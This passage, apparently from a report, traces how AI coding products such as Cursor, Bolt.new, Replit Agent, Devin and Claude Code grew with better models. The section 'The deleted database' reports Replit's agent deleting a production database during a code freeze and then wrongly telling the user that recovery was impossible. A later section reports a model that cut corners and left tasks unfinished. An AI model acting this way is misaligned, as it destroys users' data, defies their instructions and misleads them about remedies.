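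The price was about 15 times Cursor's reported annualised revenue and twice its valuation of the previous November. SpaceX was paying for Cursor's data as well as its editor. Musk said that recent versions of Grok had improved significantly after training on a large amount of that data. Millions of programmers accept, reject and correct a model's code in Cursor every day, which produces useful training data for the next model that a competitor can't get by copying the scaffold.

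### Who supplies Cursor now

Cursor's revenue has been harder to follow since the sale. SpaceX reported $7.56 billion of AI revenue for the third quarter of 2026, but *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) gives no separate figure for Cursor. If Cursor was still earning at a rate of $4 billion a year, it would have brought in a little over $500 million in the 48 days from the purchase to the end of September, or about 7% of the total. Most of the rise in SpaceX's AI revenue must have come from elsewhere, including the computing capacity it leases to other companies.

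Two of those companies are Anthropic and Google, whose models Cursor has offered to its users. Anthropic rents computers from Cursor's owner while competing with Cursor for programmers. Both sides would lose something if they stopped dealing with each other, so Cursor is better protected than it was as a startup. But every laboratory that supplies Cursor now also supplies the owner of Grok, so it has more reason to keep its best coding model for its own product. If one did, Cursor's users would have to wait for Grok or Composer to catch up, however well they had prepared for the new model.

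## Bolt.new and Replit Agent: app builders that waited for a better model

Cursor's users could choose Claude 3.5 Sonnet in an editor they already used, but people who couldn't program had little use for such an editor and needed a different product. StackBlitz, a small company, tried to build one in early 2024 but gave up because the models of the time wrote code too poorly. It tried again that summer with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and on 3 October it launched Bolt.new, which turns a written description into a working website or app. Replit, whose online programming tools already had millions of users, had launched a similar agent in September.

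### The prototype on the shelf

Eric Simons and Albert Pai started StackBlitz in 2017 to let programmers work entirely inside a web browser. By 2022 it had 2 million monthly users, most of whom paid nothing, according to Contrary Research. Annual revenue stalled at $0.7 million and the company came within weeks of shutting down, according to Poyar's *How Bolt.new hit $40M ARR in 5 months*.

In early 2023, in StackBlitz's *WebContainer API is here*, Simons invited other developers to imagine using OpenAI's models to generate live apps in the browser. StackBlitz tried this itself a year later. In a late 2024 podcast interview, Latent Space's *Bolt.new, Flow Engineering for Code Agents, and >$8m ARR in 2 months*, Simons recalled that the models he tried in January and February wrote code that was neither accurate nor fast enough. Feeding them a lot of retrieved material helped but caused other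 problems, so StackBlitz shelved the project.

Accounts differ by a few weeks on when the company first saw Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Evil Martians' *bolt.new from StackBlitz*, written by one of its contractors, gives May or June. Contrary Research says the company had early access to the model in June. Simons called it a "sneak peek". By 1 July he had committed the company to the old prototype.

He hoped Bolt would reach, at best, a couple of hundred thousand dollars of annualised revenue in its first month, and he thought the real business would be licensing StackBlitz's browser technology to other companies. If Bolt flopped, StackBlitz would delete it.

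This was a very cheap bet on a future model, since a shelved prototype costs nothing to keep. The underlying technology had taken years of work, but StackBlitz had built it for programmers and would have spent the money anyway. The danger was that the company would fail before a good enough model arrived, which might have happened if Claude 3.5 Sonnet had come out six months later.

### A development environment in a browser tab

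That technology, WebContainers, is a small operating system that runs inside a browser tab. A web app usually needs a server program as well as the page that visitors see. Many programmers write the server in JavaScript and run it with Node.js, which they normally have to install on their own computers along with the project's code packages. Simons considers this setup the hardest part of learning to code. Other online editors ran everything on remote computers and sent the results to the browser.

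StackBlitz used WebAssembly, a format that lets a browser run low-level code quickly, to start Node.js inside a browser tab. Its *Introducing WebContainers* (2021) describes how a server can work there. StackBlitz connected a simulated network inside the tab to a service worker, a browser feature that can intercept a page's requests and was originally meant to keep websites working offline. When the page requests data, a server in the same tab responds.

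WebContainers suited AI for two reasons unrelated to the original plan. First, apps run on the user's own computer, so another million users add almost nothing to StackBlitz's cost of running them, though it still pays for the model. Second, every WebContainer is the same, whereas an error on a programmer's laptop might come from some odd setting. StackBlitz can record what went wrong at each level of a WebContainer and pass it to the model.

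### From a description to a live site

Simons's mother, a retired nurse of about 70, used Bolt to make her first website, about her nursing days. A request like hers goes through these steps:

| What happens | Where it came from | Did it need the better model? |
|---|---|---|
| The user describes the site in a text box | New in 2024 | No |
| Bolt adds standing instructions and sends everything to Claude | New in 2024 | No |
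| Claude replies with a sequence of actions: write these files, install these packages, start the server | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes |
| The WebContainer carries out the actions and displays the running site | WebContainers, 2021 | No |
| If something breaks, Bolt shows the error and a "fix it" button, and Claude attempts a repair | Error recording, added to WebContainers for Bolt | Yes |
| One click publishes the site through Netlify, a hosting company | An older Netlify feature | No |

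Bolt's scaffold had to fit its environment closely. WebContainers could not apply partial edits, so Bolt's instructions, in a copy published by Mintlify, required the model always to write code in full. To change one line of a 300-line file, Claude had to write all 300 lines, and the user paid for them because Bolt charged by the token. StackBlitz later added edits that send only the changes.

Simons estimated that the model made about a tenfold difference to the result, and that good prompts and other work could improve it another three or four times. These are guesses, but the February attempt supports the idea that the model mattered more, because StackBlitz had the same browser technology then and the product still didn't work.

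The scaffold was also easy to copy. StackBlitz published Bolt's core code, and within a week outsiders had added the saved chats and checkpoints that StackBlitz's customers were asking for. One free version, described in Architecture Maps' *Bolt.diy Architecture*, now works with models from 22 suppliers.

StackBlitz eventually gave up its own agent too, though it kept WebContainers, which has no AI in it. It was planning a second version of the agent when Anthropic released the Claude Agent SDK, the toolkit Thomson Reuters used to rebuild CoCounsel, and it switched to that. StackBlitz engineer Dominic Elm explains in an Anthropic customer story, *StackBlitz は Claude を活用した AI Web 開発プラットフォームで 4 週間で ARR 400 万ドルを達成*, that the company had only a couple of people working on AI, far fewer than Anthropic had on Claude Code.

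### How long the change took

Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, according to Sacra's *Bolt.new built on Claude Sonnet and WebContainers*, and Bolt launched about three and a half months later. StackBlitz decided within a month of the release that the model was good enough. Although it already had a prototype and a finished runtime, it still spent 94 days, from 1 July to 3 October, building the product and preparing to launch it.

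The prototype probably helped StackBlitz more by letting it notice when a model was good enough than by saving it engineering work. StackBlitz had watched earlier models fail at the same job, so it could recognise success quickly. Everyone else had been able to use the same model since June, but many people only learned that it could build them a working app when they saw Bolt do it in October.

Some took longer. Alessio, one of the Latent Space hosts, saw a demonstration of Bolt and didn't bother to try it, because he had seen so many coding agents that looked good on Twitter. He signed up weeks later and was astonished that it worked. Agents like AutoGPT, which had drawn attention without working well, may therefore have slowed the spread of those that did. But Simons also mentioned a user who had failed with Bolt in its first week, came back six weeks later and loved it, so a bad first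 experience doesn't always put people off for good. (The other host had invested in StackBlitz, and the interview is a friendly one.)

Bolt reached $4 million of annualised revenue four weeks after launch, about four and a half months after Anthropic released the model. Part of this revenue came from a price change. Bolt launched with a single $9-a-month plan, and when customers used up their allowance within a day, Simons spent a weekend designing more expensive plans, up to $200.

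The date of the next milestone, $20 million in annualised revenue, is less certain. Sacra's *Cursor for non-developers* puts it eight weeks after launch, and Poyar puts it at three months. The eight-week date would mean growing from $4 million to $20 million in four weeks, which takes about $570,000 of new annualised revenue a day. Simons described half a million a day as "insane" in the sixth week, so three months is easier to believe.

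*Inside Bolt*, in Lenny's Newsletter, reported that about five months after launch, Bolt had roughly $40 million in annualized revenue, 1 million monthly users and 3 million registered users. If every subscriber paid $20 a month, that revenue would come from about 167,000 people, or one in six monthly users. The number would be lower if many chose larger plans.

Bolt also switched models in its first weeks. Anthropic updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet that autumn, and after StackBlitz adopted the update, a much larger share of visitors became customers. StackBlitz didn't have to wait three months this time, because the product already existed. But it released a new version of its agent at the same time, so it's unclear how much of the rise came from the model.

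### What Replit's agent added

Replit had less to build because it already let people write, run and publish programs in a browser. It had millions of users before ChatGPT, according to Sequoia Capital's *Replit CEO Amjad Masad on 1 Billion Developers*, but they still had to write the code or at least know what to do with it. Replit Agent took a few sentences from the user, then set up the environment, installed the packages, wrote and ran the code, and put the app online.

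Replit launched the agent in September 2024, roughly three months after Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out. That interval is weaker evidence than StackBlitz's, because work on the agent may have begun before June. Replit also released it only to paying subscribers at first and told them to treat it as "alpha" software, according to Plushcap's *September 2024 Summaries* (2024). It let everyone else try the agent free in February 2025, more than seven months after the model came out (Replit, 2025).

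Later versions of Replit Agent could work alone for longer. The first built simple apps in minutes. Agent 3, released in September 2025, periodically tested the app it was building in a real browser. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called it "10× more autonomous" in a post quoted by TestingCatalog, but the claim is hard to check without knowing what he measured.

In November 2026, Replit (2026) introduced Missions, in which many agents work towards one goal within a budget. In its example, agents built and tested a tool for monitoring Replit's own software in two days, for no more than $3,000. Two days is the elapsed time for a whole group of agents, so it can't be compared directly with the 2024 figures, which were in minutes. The agents had performance and reliability targets that software could test, but they would get much slower and vaguer feedback on another goal Replit suggests,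 winning a startup's first ten paying business customers.

An agent that works for two days could hardly depend on somebody keeping a browser tab open. Replit runs users' projects on its own computers, which costs more but suits this kind of work better. Replit must therefore keep each customer's code separate from the others'. *Inside Replit's New Sandbox Engine, Part 1* (Abdulhussein, 2026) describes how Replit rebuilt its system around small virtual machines to separate projects more strongly. Replit has hundreds of millions of projects, though a project may be anything from a homework exercise to a company's main product.

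Price has mattered too. In August 2026 Replit began offering a free mode that runs on Luna, a cheap OpenAI model. It did so partly because Luna's price had been cut by 80%, according to Forlini (2026), in *Replit taps OpenAI's low-cost Luna model for new 'Free Mode'*. With an 80% cut, the same budget buys five times as many tokens, so a fall in price can bring a capability to people who never paid for it when it was new.

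### The deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, spent 12 days building software with Replit's agent. During a code freeze, when nothing was supposed to change, the agent deleted the production database, which held the project's live data.

Lemkin asked how to get the data back. The agent told him that Replit's rollback function, which returns a project to an earlier state, could not restore a database, and that the agent had destroyed every version. According to Replit's documentation, quoted by The Stack, a rollback included database changes. Lemkin tried the rollback and it worked, according to his posts, quoted in LatestLY. Fortune (2025) reported that he thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known what recovery options it had.

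Masad called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never be possible. Over the weekend, Replit began automatically separating development databases from production ones, so that an agent working on an app could not reach its live data. It also promised better rollbacks and a mode that would let users plan with the agent without it changing their code. NDTV reported that Masad offered Lemkin a refund and an investigation.

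One deletion does not show how often such things happen, but it exposed a gap in the scaffold. Lemkin's freeze was an instruction, which a model may not follow, while separate databases work even if it doesn't. In a post on reversible storage, Replit says its engineers found early in the agent's development that giving it direct access to code and databases could be risky. They could have separated the databases with the models of 2024, and a better model would not have made the separation unnecessary.

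By August 2026 customers on Replit's Pro plan could restore a database to any point in the previous 28 days, according to ChangeRadar's *Replit*.

### How many people kept using Bolt

Many of Bolt's first customers did not stay. Simons told Asplund, in *Eric Simons, CEO of Bolt, on consumer vs. B2B vibe coding*, that people who built personal apps and side projects left quickly and could move to a rival at no cost. He gave no rate, and annualised revenue does not show how many customers leave. If a fifth of subscribers left every month, only 7% of the original group would remain after a year, but the company could still report record revenue if enough new ones joined.

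In the third quarter of 2025, StackBlitz began focusing on product and engineering teams, which he said stayed the way customers of ordinary business software do. In early 2026, business customers brought in about a quarter of its revenue, and he expected their share to pass half within the year. The company was profitable, with a gross margin of nearly 70%, which he credited largely to WebContainers.

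Some people may have left because their project was finished, as a wedding site is after the wedding. Others got most of the way and then needed a programmer. In Sacra's *Marketing executive at Bolt.new on AI code editor adoption patterns*, a marketing executive at the company said that Bolt's code usually needed more work before an app could go into production. The executive also said that many early users were front-end developers, StackBlitz's old audience, who used Bolt to write code faster.

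One user quoted by Evil Martians started an app in Bolt and finished it after about 113 chats with Bolt and 1,213 with Cursor. He warned that builders still had to deal with logins, security and deployment. WebContainers protects the builder's computer while the code runs in the browser tab, but it doesn't protect visitors to the published site from code that leaks their data.

Better models have moved that limit. When StackBlitz added Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 2026, it wrote on Bolt's site that earlier Sonnet models had struggled with changes that touched a dozen files. But StackBlitz's latest work is mostly about supplying information a model can't have on its own. Product managers were making prototypes that looked nothing like their company's other software, and engineers then rewrote them from scratch.

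Bolt now has an agent that studies a company's existing designs and components, which takes 53 minutes on average. Anyone on the team can then make a matching prototype in about five minutes. Elm says engineers can ship the resulting code almost unchanged once they connect it to the company's systems. More than 10,000 users have uploaded their designs, far fewer than the 5 million users Bolt claimed in 2025, but StackBlitz found that this kind of customer is more likely to stay.

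## Devin: an agent sold early and rebuilt for new models

In March 2024, weeks after StackBlitz had found the latest models too weak to build apps, a startup called Cognition announced Devin, an agent for harder work. Devin was meant to turn a written request into finished code while the user did something else. Cognition had bet that agents would run in the cloud for hours at a time, but in its first year the models weren't good enough, according to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026). Unlike StackBlitz, Cognition kept going. It put Devin on general sale in December 2024 and has rebuilt it several times since.

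### What the 13.86% meant

Devin works on its own computer in the cloud, with a browser, a code editor and a command line. Users can give it tasks through Slack, an office chat program, as they would a colleague. Cognition's *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* cites a score of 13.86% on a test called SWE-bench as the main evidence that Devin worked.

SWE-bench contains 2,294 real problems from popular open-source Python projects. Each pairs an issue (a bug report or feature request) with the change the project's programmers made in response. The agent gets the issue and the code as it stood before that change, and writes its own change. A program then runs the project's tests, including at least one that failed before the programmers' change and passed after it. The issue counts as solved only if all the tests pass.

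To save time, Cognition tested Devin on a random quarter of the set, 570 issues (Cognition, *SWE-bench technical report*, 2024). Devin had 45 minutes for each issue and solved 79. The sample size gives the success rate a margin of error of about three percentage points. Cognition also deleted each project's later history so that Devin couldn't look up the real fix.

The best earlier score was 1.96%, by Anthropic's Claude 2 when a separate search program chose which files it saw. Claude 2 reached 4.80% when it was given the right files. Neither figure is strictly comparable with Devin's, as Cognition acknowledged, because Devin could look through the whole project. Devin could also run its code, read the errors and try again, and 72% of its successful runs took more than ten minutes. So the scaffold probably accounts for much of Devin's lead.

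Devin solved 23 of 100 issues when Cognition showed it the final tests in advance. Some issues are nearly impossible to solve without seeing the tests. In one, the test required an error message whose exact wording nobody could have guessed.

This kind of test has become too easy for newer models. By October 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 77.2% on a version called SWE-bench Verified, according to Adaline (2025). Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), published in September, compares seven models, six of which scored between 88% and 93% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, another popular coding test. The same six scored between 20% and 58% on the harder Terminal-Bench 4.

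Cognition now publishes its own test, in which the maintainers of open-source projects specify what a code change must do for them to accept it. A change that fails an essential requirement scores zero. The best model on the latest version, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%, according to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026). Cognition's own SWE-2, which it trained from the open-weight model Kimi K3, scored 23.9%. SWE-2 had been less than five points behind Opus 5.5 on the previous version, so a company choosing by that test would have thought the two nearly equal.

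### Three successes in 20 tasks

The first detailed trial by outsiders went badly. In *Thoughts On A Month With Devin*, Husain, Flath and Whitaker (2025) report that their research group, Answer.AI, gave Devin 20 real tasks. Fourteen failed, three were inconclusive and three succeeded. The first two successes came early. Devin copied data from the note-taking program Notion into a Google spreadsheet in about an hour, with only a few minutes of a person's time. It then built a tool for tracking planets, with Whitaker giving it instructions entirely from a phone.

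The failures took several forms:

- Devin went round in circles. Asked to collect an author's 25 latest papers from Google Scholar, it got stuck trying to interpret the page.
- It wrote far too much code. Answer.AI abandoned one such attempt and did the job step by step in Cursor.
- Its work looked finished but wasn't. It produced a colour theme for a website that had no effect, because the colours on screen came from the default theme.
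- It didn't recognise an impossible task. It spent more than a day trying to do something that the hosting service Railway didn't support, and invented features along the way. (Answer.AI counted this one as inconclusive.)

GPT-4 had made the opposite mistake in WebArena, where it gave up too easily. Devin's persistence took up more of its users' time. One member of the team spent several hours on Devin's attempts at a feature, then gave up on Devin and wrote it in about 90 minutes.

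With only 20 tasks, the result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 3% to 38%. The more serious problem was that Husain and colleagues couldn't predict which tasks Devin would complete, so they couldn't give it only those.

An engineer at the AI company Liquid AI had much the same experience that December. For $212, Devin fully completed the simplest of ten tasks and partly completed another (tuliren.vercel.app's *Testing Devin* (2024)). But Liquid AI kept its subscription. By April the engineer had learned to expect Devin to do 30% to 50% of a job, and had learned to break up large functions so that Devin could test the pieces one at a time, according to tuliren.vercel.app's *Thoughts on Devin after four months* (2025).

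Cognition's own engineers had reported a breakthrough before either trial was published. They attributed it to the late-2024 update to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Cognition calls Sonnet 3.6 and which also helped Bolt. In Anthropic's *Building an autonomous AI engineer*, Cognition's chief executive, Scott Wu, says that his engineers merged 3.5 times as many pull requests a week once they began using the updated model. Outsiders were probably testing Devin with the same model or a similar one. Both accounts can be true, since Cognition's engineers knew which tasks to hand over and their projects were already set up for the agent. The number of pull requests may also have been very small before the increase.

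### What Cognition and its customers have reported since

Devin's share of the commits in Cognition's own projects rose from 16% in January 2026 to 80% in March, according to Latent Space's *The Age of Async Agents*. Walden Yan, a Cognition co-founder, said there that merged pull requests had grown sevenfold in two or three months, while the number of engineers had grown by about 10%.

Together, these figures suggest a smaller increase in total output than either does alone. If Devin made 16 of 100 commits in January and its commits grew sevenfold, as its pull requests did, it later made 112. If that is 80% of the new total, the total is 140, and people made 28, down from 84. Total commits would then have risen by 40%, and much of Devin's growth would have come from doing work that people used to do. This assumes that both figures cover the same months and that pull requests stayed the same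 size.

The most detailed customer figures come from Itaú, a Brazilian bank. Nearly 17,000 of its engineers were on Cognition's platform by April, and they were moving old programs to new systems five to six times faster, according to Cognition (2026). At that rate, a six-month migration would take four or five weeks. Devin also automatically fixed 70% of the security flaws found by static analysis, which scans code without running it. Cognition's later fundraising post, *More Devins in More Places*, gives this as 70% of "security vulnerabilities", a much bigger claim. The flaws that scanners find are the kinds that are easiest to describe and check, so they suit an agent unusually well.

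Anthropic lists Goldman Sachs, Mercedes-Benz and the US Army among the organisations where Cognition has deployed Devin, but gives no results for any of them. gentic.news' *Devin* reports secondhand that 67% of Devin's pull requests on well-defined tasks get merged. Even if that figure is right, it is weak evidence of how Devin performs on tasks like Answer.AI's, many of which were vague or new.

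Cole Murray, a consultant who builds similar agents, told Latent Space that the wider change came around December 2025, about 21 months after Cognition announced Devin. With Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, he said, an agent could turn a good written specification into a finished pull request with very little friction.

### Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5

On 29 September 2025, the day Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, Cognition made the model available in Devin after testing it internally for a few days. Devin's planning scores rose by 18% and its scores on complete tasks by 12%, the biggest jump since Sonnet 3.6, according to *Announcing Devin Agent Preview with Sonnet 4.5* (Marcu, 2025). But the model behaved so differently from earlier ones that Cognition had to rethink Devin's architecture. It released the rebuilt agent as a preview the same day and kept the old one for customers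 who preferred it.

The main difference was how the model handled its limited context window, which an agent on a long task fills with files, test results and its own earlier messages. Cognition reported that Sonnet 4.5 was the first model to keep track of the limit. As it approached the limit, it summarised its work and made quicker decisions to finish. Cognition called this "context anxiety" and found that the model sometimes cut corners or left a task undone even when it had plenty of room left (Fortune, 2025).

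Suppose the context window holds 200,000 tokens and the model starts to hurry at 150,000. A quarter of the window is wasted, and the agent may submit a faulty bug fix because it skipped the final test run that would have revealed the error. A scaffold written for earlier models doesn't guard against this, because those models didn't do it.

Sonnet 4.5 also wrote its thoughts and observations into files. timkellogg.me's *Sonnet 4.5 is not fungible* (2025), a comment from the same day, says Cognition had to rewrite Devin because of this and the summarising. A scaffold for long tasks normally has its own way of shortening the history and storing what the agent has learned. If the model does this too, the agent keeps two sets of notes, which may disagree. The comment also suggests that Anthropic had trained habits from Claude Code into the model. If so, a company with a different scaffold was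 buying a model already trained to work with Claude Code's.

Other new behaviour helped. Marcu wrote that the model was good at testing its own code, which let Devin work for longer and take on harder tasks.

Cognition says the rebuilt Devin was twice as fast as the old one and scored 12% better on the company's internal Junior Developer Evals. It is hard to say how much of this came from the rewrite, because Marcu credits what looks like the same 12% to the model. If swapping the model alone would have raised the score as much, the rewrite may mainly have made Devin faster. It is also unclear whether the 12% is a relative increase or percentage points, so a starting score of 50% could have risen to either 56% or 62%.

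Anthropic had told customers that Sonnet 4.5 was "a drop-in replacement" for its earlier models, which was true in that old requests still worked. But, as with GPT-5.5, instructions written for older models can keep a new one from performing as well as it could, so someone has to find and remove them.

Cognition has had to do this repeatedly. With OpenAI's o1-preview in 2024, it found that asking the model to think out loud, which had helped older models, often gave worse results than asking only for the answer (Cognition's *A review of OpenAI’s o1 and how we evaluate coding agents*). Yan told Latent Space that much of a later rewrite, for Claude Sonnet 3.7, was removing parts Devin no longer needed. When Claude Opus 4.6 got a million-token context window, Cognition could stop splitting large code changes into pieces for its reviewing agent. The reviews improved and the scaffold got simpler,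 according to a customer's comment in Anthropic's *Kontextfenster mit 1 Mio. Tokens*.

Wu told Anthropic that 50 to 70 engineers work on fitting models into Cognition's products, since prompts, tools and safeguards all have to suit the particular model. Assuming each engineer costs $300,000 a year, that is $15 million to $21 million a year. The cost of building early, C in the inequality at the start, therefore recurs with each new model. A company as small as StackBlitz would struggle to keep up.

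Devin's customers could still use both the new model and the rebuilt agent on release day. Yan said in the same interview that Cognition usually swaps in a new model on the first day if it is confident that the model is better in every respect. The Sonnet 4.5 case is good evidence that a model swap takes skilled work, but not that this work must delay the spread of a new capability, since a large, practised team needed only a few days of early access.

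### Manus and the attempt to be independent of models

The makers of Manus, a general-purpose agent, tried to design a product that would survive changes of model. Manus' *Context Engineering for AI Agents* compares progress in models to a rising tide and says they want Manus to be "the boat, not the pillar stuck to the seabed". They focused on context engineering, which means choosing what text the model sees at each step, rather than training their own model. This let them ship improvements in hours, where training would have taken weeks.

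They had nevertheless rebuilt the agent's framework four times, in less than a year according to tianpan.co's *Six Context Engineering Techniques That Make Manus Work in Production* (2026). They did so each time because they had a better idea about context, and the article states explicitly that model changes were not the reason. Unlike Devin's rewrites, then, Manus's show that a scaffold can go out of date just because its makers learn more, even if the model stays the same.

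*Context Engineering*, a guide to the subject, lists the six methods they settled on. Each makes different assumptions about the model.

| Method | How it works | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the cache | Every request begins with the same text as the one before, so the supplier can reuse its earlier calculations | Reused text is cheaper and faster to process; the model's ability doesn't matter |
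| Block tools without removing them | The list of tools never changes, but software stops the model from choosing unsuitable ones | The product can restrict what the model chooses |
| Use files as memory | Long material goes into files that the agent can reopen | The model can tell when it needs a file again |
| Repeat the to-do list | The agent keeps rewriting its goals, which puts them near the end of the context | The model neglects goals it read long ago |
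| Keep errors | Failed actions stay in the history | The model can learn from a failure it can see |
| Avoid repetitive examples | Software varies the form of similar records | The model copies patterns in its own history |

The first method mostly saves money. A typical Manus task takes about 50 tool calls, and the model reads around 100 tokens for each one it writes, according to *Manus Context Engineering*. Suppose a task requires reading a million tokens, at $3 per million, and writing 10,000, at $15 per million. The reading costs $3 and the writing 15 cents. If 90% of the text read is reused, and the supplier charges a tenth of the usual price for reused text, the reading costs 57 cents. A product that switched to a much cleverer model would keep this saving if the new supplier also offered a discount.

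Whether keeping errors helps depends much more on the model. AutoGPT also kept them, but GPT-4 still repeated its failed searches. In Sinha and colleagues' experiments, wrong answers planted in the history made some models do worse. Those mistakes carried no error message, so the comparison with Manus is loose. Still, a method that helps a good model could hurt a weak one.

The to-do list has the opposite problem. It makes up for a weakness, so a model that remembers its goals would only waste tokens by repeating them. A model that writes its own notes, as Sonnet 4.5 does, may also duplicate the files. Manus was usefully independent of any one supplier, but it still depended on what models of a certain period could and couldn't do. *Context Engineering for AI Agents* (2025), an article written after a webinar with the team's leader, Yichao Ji, describes further changes the team had made by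 December 2025 to deal with long contexts, cooperation between agents, and the choice of tools.

### An 862-bit number

On 3 September 2026 Eric Lu of Cognition announced that he had factored RSA-260, a 260-digit (862-bit) number. It is one of a set of challenge numbers used to test the security of RSA encryption, which relies on the difficulty of factoring the product of two large primes. The previous record, 829 bits, had stood since 2020.

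According to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026), Lu used Devin. Agents adapted existing open-source software to run on GPUs, the chips that also run AI models, and Lu ran it on idle machines. An early report in Scientific American said the feat seemingly involved no AI. In a passage quoted on Hacker News, Lu estimated that the work took about 4,900 GPU-days, worth some $400,000 at market prices.

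Devin had improved greatly since it got stuck on a Google Scholar page. But factoring suits agents unusually well, because anyone can check the answer by multiplication and measure immediately whether a change has made the program faster. Lu also worked for Cognition, which made Devin, and had access to a great many spare chips. Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number with Claude, so Devin's scaffold gave Cognition no lasting lead in this kind of work.

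### Which early investments lasted

Cognition's most durable code manages the machines Devin works on, and it depends little on how clever the model is. Cognition first ran Devin on ordinary cloud machines, which could take ten minutes to resume after a pause, so it built its own system for starting, saving and restoring them. It also kept the "brain", the part that decides what to do, off the machine where the code runs. A customer can therefore put only a few passwords on that machine, and the agent can't leak the rest. Murray told Latent Space that he considers this design better, though harder to build. Cognition has rebuilt the machines many times, but every model since 2024 has needed somewhere to run code.

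The code that guided the model became outdated faster, though Playbooks were a partial exception. Cognition let customers write Playbooks that spell out the steps of a repeated job, much as Adept's users did. According to AI Engineer's account of a 2025 talk by Wu, they suited migrations, where engineers make the same kind of change over and over. Because the steps describe the customer's work, they stay useful with a better model, even if it needs fewer of them, though Cognition had to rebuild the memory system that went with them.

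Cognition's tests have been useful mainly for checking whether a new model has broken something customers rely on. They cover small skills, such as finding the right file, as well as whole tasks. They are less useful for showing that a model is better. Silas Alberti, who leads research at Cognition, said in Anthropic's July article that "we trust no eval", because models had often done well on tests and then failed in use. The company has its best programmers work with each new model for a day and asks whether they would keep the code. Tests also become less useful over time, and Cognition has had to replace even FrontierCode with a harder version.

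By selling Devin early, Cognition lost goodwill with people like those at Answer.AI, who went back to tools they could steer, but it gained time to learn how large organisations adopt an agent. It now sends engineers to connect Devin to customers' systems and train their staff, which a better model doesn't do by itself. This work is probably a stronger advantage than the agent's code. Murray built an open-source equivalent fairly quickly, starting from another company's blog post, and thinks the main pieces are easy to copy.

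Experience seems to have mattered most, because Cognition used it each time to decide what to keep and what to delete. But it had to keep renewing that experience. In mid-2025 Cognition advised developers against systems in which several agents work together. Ten months later it was running several such systems for its customers, as ZenML describes. By July 2026 Alberti could leave Claude Fable 5 working overnight and find eight hours of real progress in the morning. Cognition had started building for an agent that could do that more than two years earlier.

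## Claude Code: a laboratory building for its own next model

Cognition had to keep adapting Devin to models that Anthropic trained, and from 2025 it also had to compete with Anthropic's own coding agent, Claude Code. Boris Cherny, an Anthropic engineer, wrote the first version in September 2024. He later recalled that the model he had then was not very good at coding. TMTPost's *亲历者讲述* dates Claude Code's public debut to February 2025. That was a preview, and general release followed in May. By August 2026 Claude Code was earning roughly $15 billion a year.

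### A prototype ahead of its model

Cherny wanted to learn Anthropic's API, so he wrote a small chat program for the terminal, the window where programmers type commands. He chose the terminal so he wouldn't have to build a user interface. He then used an example from Anthropic's documentation to let the model run commands, and asked it what music he was listening to. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a script that looked up the answer in his music player, which he hadn't thought it could do.

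Colleagues began using the prototype within days, at first mostly for supporting tasks such as saving versions of code, operating servers and writing simple tests. By late 2024, use inside Anthropic had grown so quickly that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked Cherny whether he was forcing engineers to use it.

Cherny's estimates leave it unclear how far the product was ahead of the model. In a podcast interview in early 2026, he recalled that Claude Code wrote perhaps 10% of his code in February 2025. But in Latent Space's *Claude Code*, recorded in spring 2025, he estimated that Claude had written 80% to 90% of Claude Code's own code. His colleagues may have relied on it more than he did. The lower figure, which makes the bet on a better model look bolder, is also a recollection from a year later.

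In the 2026 interview, Cherny advised founders to find the limits of what today's model can do and build for the model they expect in about six months. He admitted the advice is odd, because a product that doesn't work yet can't find a market. But he argued that a company that perfects a product for today's model will lose to one that built for the next. Cat Wu, Claude Code's product manager, told Latent Space that her horizon was three months and called the number arbitrary. Her team had a clearer idea of how models would improve. It expected them to get better at finding the information they need, finishing every part of a task and combining tools.

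Anthropic could follow this advice much more easily than a startup. Its engineers used Claude Code for free and became more productive, so the tool was worth having before anyone paid for it. Anthropic also had some control over whether the next model would be good enough, because it was training that model.

### One task in the terminal

Claude Code gives the model a small set of general tools, about a dozen in 2025, for tasks such as reading and editing files, searching, and running commands. It has few fixed workflows, so the model mostly chooses the order of steps. A project's standing instructions go in a file called CLAUDE.md, which Claude Code automatically adds to the model's context.

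Cherny described building a small website this way. With Claude Code's usual permissions, the task goes roughly like this:

1. He drags a picture of the design into the terminal and asks Claude to build it.
2. The model looks through the project's existing files. It can read files without asking.
3. It writes the code. Claude Code asks before it edits a file or runs a command, unless he has already allowed that kind of action.
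4. The first version works but looks "a little bit crummy". He tells Claude to open the page in Puppeteer, a program that controls a web browser, and keep improving it until it matches the design.
5. The model looks at the page, compares it with the picture and changes the code. After three or four rounds they match.

Nobody had written a procedure for turning pictures into websites. The model could check its work against the picture, just as models in Cursor can check theirs against a project's tests.

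This freedom made Claude Code expensive. In spring 2025 an active user spent about $6 a day on it, or $126 over 21 working days. Cursor charged $20 a month, about a sixth as much, so early users weren't choosing Claude Code for its price.

### What Anthropic removed

Cherny said in early 2026 that no part of Claude Code was more than six months old, but the removals had several causes. The table's middle two rows come from an experimental scaffold that Anthropic built to make agents work for hours, and the rest come from Claude Code.

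| Component | Why Anthropic had it | What happened | Was a better model the reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index of the codebase | To find relevant code | The model searches with ordinary commands instead | Partly |
| Context resets | Claude Sonnet 4.5 hurried as its context window filled up | Dropped with Opus 4.5 | Yes |
| Sprints, which split a project into single features | To keep the model on track | Dropped with Opus 4.6 | Yes |
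| Tool for listing a folder's contents | To control which folders the model could see | Dropped when the same control covered typed commands | No |
| Details of every file the model read | So that users could catch mistakes | Hidden, then restored as an option after complaints | Yes, but some users disagreed |

Cherny told Latent Space that letting the model search for itself beat the index "by a lot", though he based this mostly on how it felt to use. An index also goes out of date as the code changes, and a company has to store it somewhere secure. Searching avoids both problems but takes more time and tokens.

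Anthropic's *Harness design for long-running application development* (2026) describes the experimental scaffold more carefully. A context reset starts a fresh agent with a written handover from the previous one. Sonnet 4.5 needed resets because of the "context anxiety" that also affected Devin, but Opus 4.5 mostly didn't have it. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* says the resets had become "dead weight".

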